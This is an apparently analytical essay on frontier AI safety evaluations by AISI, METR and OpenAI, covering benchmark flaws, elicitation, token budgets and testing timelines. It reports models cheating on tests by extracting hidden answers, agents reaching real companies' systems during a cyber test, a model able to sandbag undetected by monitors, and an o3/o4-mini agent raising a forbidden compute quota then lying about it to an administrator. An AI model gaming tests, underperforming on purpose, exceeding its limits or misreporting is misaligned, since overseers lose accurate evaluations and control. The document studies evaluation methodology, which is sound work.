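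Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and notes that a large jump in capability doesn't always require a new model. A company that tests one checkpoint and releases another could therefore miss such a jump.

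With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six successes could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, a gap at least this large would occur in about 37% of comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

A long test can show how small differences in reliability compound over many steps, which a set of short tests can't. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and can't retry, it will finish 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 73% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on single-step tests, but the second would be nearly four times as likely to complete the attack. Real models can retry and some steps are harder than others, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

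Counting steps also gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, halfway through the network, before any model had reached the end. A pass-or-fail test would not have recorded that progress.

The computing cost is modest. The Decoder reports that one run with AISI's full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs would cost less than $1,000. A run with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. The larger expense is the expert work needed to build a realistic network, and models can soon become too capable for that network to challenge them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nearly completed the whole simulation.

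Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also expects scores to keep rising with more computation.

### What happens when somebody defends the network

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access to them, and says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. In May AISI was developing ranges with active defences, but in July it still listed their absence as a limitation.

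The omission may matter a great deal, because an undefended network hardly tests the ability to avoid detection, the skill in which models seem to have improved least. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 49% of challenges in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra in 52% in September 2026. Over the same period, success rates rose more for skills that an undefended network does reward, from 79% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 80% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular may have used a different selection of challenges each time, so the exact changes are uncertain.

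A model that scores low on evasion can still do harm, since many real organisations have weak defences. But OpenAI's definition of High includes attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and a test without defenders provides little evidence about such attacks.

### Tests for Critical

OpenAI's older cyber tests quickly became too easy for its models. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By the time OpenAI published the system card for Astra in September 2026, it had retired both capture the flag and CVE-Bench as saturated.

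One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

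OpenAI responded with a version of the test that contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have memorized those two, so its use of them is much better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

The most realistic tests used current, widely deployed software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

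Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed 9 of the 10 long scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI described the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened. The two organisations may be using the word differently, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI is withholding the products' names until their makers can repair the flaws.

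In August, OpenAI cited both test results and expert assessments when it first said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. Using both was sensible because a perfect score on known flaws couldn't have shown whether the model could find new ones, and two successful attacks in a laboratory don't show how often it would succeed elsewhere.

### A mid-career engineer in test form

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if its effect on the company's research equals that of giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. In its system cards, OpenAI shortens this to a model equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer", which describes the model's skill rather than its effect. A skilled model could have little effect if researchers had to check every line of its work. OpenAI's self-improvement tests measure what the model can do alone,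 not how much faster researchers work with it.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex four tests of this kind:

- reproducing code changes that OpenAI staff had made, with hidden tests to check the result
- winning at least a bronze medal in 30 machine-learning competitions
- replicating 10 published AI papers from scratch
- diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported only two tests, a set of code changes and the 20 diagnoses, and concluded that it could rule out High. Seven months later it had dropped both. The coding test was becoming saturated, and some of the diagnosis problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions. Any model would have failed those problems, so part of the evidence for ruling out High was weaker than it looked. The conclusion may still have been right, since the model did about as well as its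 predecessors on both tests.

The suite that OpenAI used for Astra is closer to real research work. In the most relevant test, the model has to find 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra found 32 of them (78.05%). OpenAI reports that this is below the indicative threshold for High, but with so few bugs, the score is compatible with a true success rate between about 63% and 88% on bugs of this kind. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so if the threshold were 80%, finding one more would have taken Astra past it.

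The other four tests cover narrower parts of the job. The model writes fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speeds up the training of a small language model, improves an existing model within five hours, and competes in 72 updated machine-learning contests. OpenAI cautions that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and operate a frontier training run.

All five tests give the model a defined task and a way to measure success. A mid-career engineer also has to work out what a colleague needs, notice when an experiment is testing the wrong thing, and decide when to give up on an idea. If a model is excellent at the defined tasks but poor at the rest, its scores would overstate its effect on research. The scores could also understate that effect, because a company that can run thousands of copies at once might gain a lot from a model that is worse than one good engineer.

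### Broken questions and leaked answers

OpenAI's audits of two public coding benchmarks show how easily such scores can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software. For each one, the model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier one, with three engineers reviewing each problem.

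OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required details that weren't in the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

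These flaws make scores understate ability, because correct work fails. If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6% on the full benchmark. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the remaining room for improvement may have been less than three points, not nearly 20.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

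Both errors can affect the same score. A model that could solve 376 of the 418 remaining problems (90%) but none of the 82 flawed ones would score 75.2% overall. If it had also memorised the answers to 31 flawed problems, it would score 81.4%, which is closer to 90% only because one error partly cancels the other.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249.

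This time some flaws clearly made models look better than they were. The engineers said the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks was a test that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, so even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the 30% that were broken, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

The first audit was unlikely to find many lenient tests, because these pass bad work and OpenAI had examined only problems that a model often failed. The same applies to a company's own safety tests. Staff who investigate only surprising failures will mostly find reasons to raise a model's score, and the reverse is true if they investigate only surprising successes.

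OpenAI did not use either benchmark to judge self-improvement in these coding models. But it writes that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is part of its Preparedness Framework, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If a benchmark that engineers carefully checked still contained at least 82 bad problems, a private test that fewer people have seen may well contain some too.

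### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when the questions are sound, testers have to decide what to do when a model breaks the rules. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR knows roughly how long each task takes a skilled person, and it estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model would complete half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates, depending on how it scores such attempts:

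| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle interval extends up to about five and a half years of full-time work. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is also large relative to the pace of AI progress. AISI calculates that time horizons on METR's tasks, measured at 80% reliability, have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 19 months.

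All three methods have a clear fault. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task when it may have just found a quicker way around it. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the danger being tested. For self-improvement it makes sense to do so, because a research assistant that finds the answer key instead of fixing the code doesn't speed up research. In a hacking test, breaking into the part of the system that holds the answer may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating by all five frontier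 models in the study.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable, but evaluators can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

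### What a threshold has to specify in advance

METR's experience shows that fixing the number for an indicative threshold in advance isn't enough. On a test with ten long tasks and a threshold of 50%, a model might solve three tasks honestly, fail two and cheat on five. It would score 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if testers ignore those five tasks. Staff could still decide whether the model crosses the threshold by choosing how to count cheating.

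To prevent this, a company would have to fix the scoring rule along with the number, and specify which version of the test it will use, how many attempts the model gets, and whether an unintended solution counts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's fall from 82% to 60% shows how much the choice of scenarios alone can affect a score.

A company that settled every detail of a test in advance couldn't correct faults that come to light only when testers read what the model did. OpenAI was right to stop using diagnosis problems that nobody could solve, even though it had already relied on them. A company could allow such corrections and still limit its discretion by reporting the score before and after each one. If the two scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold, it could treat the test as inconclusive and order a deep dive. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's three results would have triggered a deep dive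 for any threshold between 12 and 270 hours.

### When the agents leave the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's real systems during a cyber evaluation, which taught testers something about real capability that the scores had not shown. A score records whether an agent completed its task. An agent that goes outside the test may score low for failing the task or high for finding the answer elsewhere, and neither score describes what it did to a real company's systems.

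Other testers had similar problems. While AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, agents took action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Realistic tests take money and expert time, and the features that make them more informative can also make them less safe to run.

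The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence than a simulated attack in one respect, since nobody had designed the target to be beatable. But researchers can repeat a simulated attack and count the failures, while a single break-in doesn't show how often the same agents would succeed, or how they would do against a better-defended company.

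## How far tests understate what a model can do

A model may score low because it is weak, or because its testers drew out only part of its ability. Drawing out a model's ability is called elicitation, and under-elicitation means that testers get less from the model than a capable and determined user would. This can cause a test to miss a dangerous model, so a pass provides less assurance.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI undertakes to approximate "the full capability" that the attacker in its threat model could extract. It makes four promises about how it will do this:

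- to use the most capable settings that the system offers
- to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if this requires a separate variant of the model
- to use the best scaffolds available at the time (a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further attempts)
- to match the testing to the access that users will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI is going to publish its weights

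OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving.

These promises are demanding, but they don't specify how much computation, how many attempts or how much fine-tuning is enough. That depends on the attacker. A criminal group that wants to break into a bank can let a model work for days, whereas a novice with questions about cell cultures probably won't train a custom model. Testers can also give a model too much help, for example by telling it whether each answer is correct when a real user couldn't know.

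### Refusals and scaffolds

Refusals are the easiest form of under-elicitation to detect because they are hard to mistake for ignorance. A vague answer that omits the important step is harder to interpret. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes an extreme case of refusal in gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. On long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

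A poor scaffold is also harder to notice, because the model seems to be attempting the task throughout. Scaffolds commonly let the model submit only one answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lifted this restriction on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. Performance rose by 6 to 17 percentage points after the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the gain was 25 points when the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't.

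Part of this gain comes from generous scoring. The researchers gave credit if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The generous scoring suits cybersecurity, where a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, better than it suits laboratory advice, where the person following it might find out weeks later or never.

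A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help much. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point in a hacking challenge and choose the best one, but this improved its scores only slightly.

### Computing budget per attempt

An agent uses tokens every time it reads a file, tries a command or works out why the command failed. Testers normally cap the total, and an agent that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was close to finishing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

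The token cap has a large effect on measured ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. AISI had earlier calculated, using the smaller cap, that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, raising the cap increased the estimate by as much as about 13 months of progress would.

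AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, illustrates how this could affect a threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, and AISI found that success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling, so each would add about 5.4 points. If the indicative threshold were 20%, this model would score 17.5% at 10 million tokens and pass as safe, but it would cross the threshold at about 14 million.

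Low token caps affected results less before November 2025, because many models soon stopped making progress anyway. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap can hide more of their ability with each generation. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger cap, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

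More computation doesn't help everywhere. The table gives the average gains in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* from raising budgets above those that evaluators usually report. The last column roughly converts each gain to a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
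| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the researchers raised its budget by only about a third. HealthBench is a real exception, since using 625 times as many tokens barely raised the score. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. A hacking agent can do this, but a model answering written biology questions usually can't. Small budgets therefore probably understate ability more in OpenAI's cybersecurity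 tests than in its written biology tests, although results on Humanity's Last Exam show that extra computation can help with written questions too.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive security challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive test. Agents on the defensive test often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed an essential clue.

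Too much computation can even lower a score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two fairly small models did best on competition mathematics with 12,000 tokens of reasoning and became less accurate beyond that. They were solving short problems by reasoning alone, so the result doesn't contradict AISI's findings about agents with tools. But a company that promises to draw out a model's full capability has to try several settings, not just the highest.

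One way to choose a budget is to calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 2% of the time, for a cost per success of $100. If a larger budget raises the cost of an attempt to $10 and the success rate to 20%, the cost per success falls to $50. At $20 and 25%, it rises to $80. AISI and Irregular recommend finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. An economical attacker would choose that budget, but an attacker who needs just one success against a valuable target may be willing to pay more.

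### Repeated attempts

Testers can also give a model more chances at the same task. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a task with *p* = 1%, 12 attempts give an 11% chance of seeing a success, 100 give 63% and 367 give 97.5%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a model solves 20% of a suite on a single attempt. If it has a 20% chance on every task, 12 attempts will raise its score to 93%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, 12 attempts will leave its score at 20%.

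Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional hacking challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They point out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is less useful when the user can't recognise the right answer. The user can still take the most common answer, but when Wallace and colleagues tried this on a multiple-choice biology test, scores didn't improve. This method corrects occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes most of the time.

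With a fixed token budget, more attempts mean shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short attempts solved 61% of questions and the long one 42%. On FrontierMath, the short attempts were ahead by only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse with short attempts than with the long one.

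*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at large budgets, starting a new attempt became a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. Thorough testers therefore need to vary both the length and the number of attempts.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow subject, changes the model itself. Anyone with the skill and hardware can do it to an open-weight model, and OpenAI can't take the weights back once it has released them. Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to do what a well-funded attacker might do with the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

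The researchers started from a nearly finished version of the model and used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including a set of laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

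Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test but scored below o3 on the other internal biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with web browsing.

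Training on hacking barely changed hacking scores. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which the training did little to correct.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the SAG reviewed this work and concluded that the larger model had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning.

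That conclusion depends heavily on o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues removed o3's refusals for the biology comparison, but they didn't give it the same specialist training. Stein-Perlman thought o3's biology scores suggested that it had the dangerous capability. If he was right, a score slightly below o3's is not very reassuring.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. These limits could make the fine-tuned model look weaker than an attacker's version. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the study may overstate how far gpt-oss is ahead of them. The study was designed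 to find the worst case but still produced a lower bound, though a much more informative one than a test of the release version would give.

### The fine-tuning promised for other models

OpenAI has published much less evidence of this kind about models whose weights it hasn't released. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argued that companies underestimate their models by not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests. He called its vision "truly laudable" but couldn't tell from its public reports whether it was keeping the commitment.

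According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentions a biology result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gives none for newer models.

According to Outsource Accelerator, OpenAI said in its reply about automation that it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That assurance doesn't show which models OpenAI fine-tuned.

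Version 2 of the framework came out a few days later. The promise that Adler accused OpenAI of dropping appears there only as an example of how to match tests to the access people will have to a model, and it applies when OpenAI is about to publish the model's weights.

One reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that someone who can only send prompts to a model can't retrain it, so a fine-tuned version may overstate what that person could achieve. But fine-tuning gives testers some idea of what better prompts and scaffolds might achieve later, and of what a thief could do with stolen weights. A commenter on Adler's post who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests recalled warning in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of them. That seems too strong, because a high score is a useful warning however the testers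 obtained it, though the objection is stronger when applied to low scores.

### Improvements found after release

Another commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, because people keep building scaffolds for it. Someone in the same thread agreed but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

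Falling prices can have a similar effect without any new technique. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker can buy twice as many with the same money, which in AISI's illustration would add about 5 points to the success rate. OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation methods and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't commit to retesting a released model by any particular date.

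If OpenAI discovers that it underestimated a model it hosts, it can add safeguards or restrict access, but it can't do either for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to put more effort into elicitation before publishing weights.

### Models that recognise a test

More tokens or attempts won't necessarily raise the score of a model that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. To sandbag only on tests, a model has to be able to recognise them. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run, though a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it.

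In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests that push the model to evade the monitors, so the result is evidence of what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also looks for cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but it can count only the cases where the model writes that reasoning down. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things, so a low count could be misleading.

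Under the framework, OpenAI can respond to deliberate underperformance by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by using a "conservative upper bound" on the score the model would get if it tried. Fine-tuning may help with the first, because it rewards the model for doing well. A sudden jump in the score after very little training would suggest that the model had been deliberately underperforming.

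The upper bound is harder to calculate when a model may give wrong answers on purpose. OpenAI already allows for refusals by counting each one as a correct answer, but testers can't tell which wrong answers were deliberate. If they counted every wrong answer as correct, every model would score 100%.

### A margin below the real threshold

Stein-Perlman proposes a buffer between the indicative threshold and the score a company considers dangerous. This would allow for under-elicitation, but it is hard to decide how large the buffer should be.

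One clue is how quickly the score is still rising when the test ends. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures this as:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Doubling the tokens is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the gain is 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, an attacker who used 500 million tokens could expect a score of about 53%. A company that considered 50% dangerous and wanted to guard against such an attacker should therefore set the indicative threshold for its 50-million-token test at about 40%, which this model would exceed.

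The trend may not continue. *When Agents Slow Down* found that gains shrink at large budgets, and if that holds here, the margin would be larger than necessary. But on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens, so the tests did not measure the most those models could do.

To allow for better techniques, a company could retest its old models with current scaffolds. If a model that scored 35% at release scores 46% a year later, better techniques added 11 points in that year. Adding those points to the allowance for computation would probably count some of the improvement twice, because a better scaffold and more computation may help a model recover from the same mistakes. But newer models tend to gain more from extra computation, so a margin based on old models could be too small. The company would need to estimate the margin again for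 each major release.

OpenAI doesn't publish a margin, and its indicative thresholds for High in biology are experts' scores with nothing subtracted.

A margin would have changed some of Astra's results. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, Astra scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. A 9-point margin would have put it over all four thresholds instead of three, though OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway. The tests for Critical matter more because OpenAI relied on them to clear the model. Astra's best result on the virus-packaging test was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600, so a margin of 0.08 would have turned that pass into a warning.

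Nobody has measured the errors in biology tests well enough to justify going without a safety margin. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't need one because written tests overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory, and this may partly offset the tests' failure to show everything the model can do. That argument doesn't apply to hacking tests, where the model carries out the attack itself.

### Whether automation makes the problem worse

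Automation makes it much easier to give models large budgets and many attempts. AISI reports an average cost of about $10 per run at its limit of 50 million tokens, with no run costing more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs, would cost about $3,550, far less than the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker might spend on fine-tuning. Costs grow quickly on hard tasks, where each further gain requires doubling the budget, but a human red team could hardly repeat the same work 355 times.

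Other parts of elicitation still depend on people. Staff have to collect specialist training data, improve the scaffold and read transcripts to see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a command timed out. When Wallace and colleagues examined their model's failures, they found that the model often misunderstood the time limits on its tools. A team that only runs the tests and collects the scores would miss this. How much of this work staff can do depends partly on how long they have before the release.

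Giving every model in an automated suite the same settings makes scores comparable, but a token limit that was ample for a 2024 model may hide much of what a 2026 model can do. AISI now tests models at several token limits and recommends reporting how scores change across all of them.

A company could also run its suite with a fixed setup to track progress between models, and separately with the strongest elicitation its staff can manage to get the scores it compares with the threshold. If OpenAI published the token budget, the number of attempts and the score at each budget, readers could see how close it came to eliciting the full capability it promises to measure.

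## What is lost when testing takes days instead of months

A testing period has to leave time for testers to run the tests, try to draw out more of the model's ability, and investigate odd results. It also has to leave the company time to act on the findings, for instance by adding a safeguard or delaying the release. OpenAI's claim that automation has made testing faster is convincing for running the tests but much less so for the other work.

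Whether automation can explain the fall in testing time from months to days that the Financial Times reported depends on how testers used to spend those months. Suppose a company spent 30 working days running tests, 20 on elicitation and investigation, and 10 acting on the results. If automation cuts the first 30 days to one, the total falls from 60 days to 31. If the company allows only 10 days, it has nine left for the other work, which used to take 30, and automation doesn't explain that cut. But if running the tests had taken 55 of the 60 days, cutting that to one would bring the total down to six.

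### How much time automation saves

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. That would take one GPU about 80 years, but 10,000 GPUs could do it in 70 hours. Developers can divide up capability tests in the same way as this safeguards test, but they can't divide up a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours on its attack on a browser, and extra copies of the model would not necessarily have shortened that. As models take on longer tasks, the shortest possible testing period will grow.

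Automation also saves staff some investigation time. When METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used a monitor based on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and staff judged that 14 of them involved actual cheating. At 15 minutes a run, reading the flagged runs would take about 7 hours, compared with 96 hours for all 385.

But people still had to decide what counted as cheating and whether the tasks were fair, and their decisions changed the result. Counting the 14 runs as failures reduced METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon from about 3.8 hours to 2.7. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised it to about 3.5 hours.

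Testers discover some behaviour only by following up on what a model did. OpenAI describes a test of o3 and o4-mini by Apollo Research in which an agent had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent training run, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When an administrator asked about this, the agent falsely claimed to have stayed within the limit and made up another explanation. A test that recorded only whether the training run went ahead would have counted this as a success.

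Mistakes in the tests can also take time to find. OpenAI published Astra's scores on a set of health questions on 3 September 2026 and corrected them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. These questions don't measure a dangerous capability, but a similar mistake in a test that does could go unnoticed until well after a release.

Automation shortens testing more than it shortens the time a company needs to act on the results. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to Lucas Sato's answers to readers' questions about the evaluation, and OpenAI released the model six days later. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists a shorter gap for o1-preview, which OpenAI launched three days after METR's evaluation ended. In a few days, a company can postpone a launch, but it probably can't build and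 test a new safeguard. OpenAI can gain time by starting on safeguards early, as it promises in its framework, but only for dangers it already expects.

### Documented testing periods

The table shows how long outside testers worked on OpenAI's models. Many of the dates come from a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model, checking only some of the entries. A dash means the list gives times for a model but no limits.

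| Model and date | Tester | Testing period | Version tested | What the testers could not do or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access not stated | Not stated | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, then 6 weeks after it | Snapshots from several stages of training | – |
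| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Not stated | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Earlier checkpoints | Used only simple scaffolds; could not rule out sandbagging from the models' outputs |
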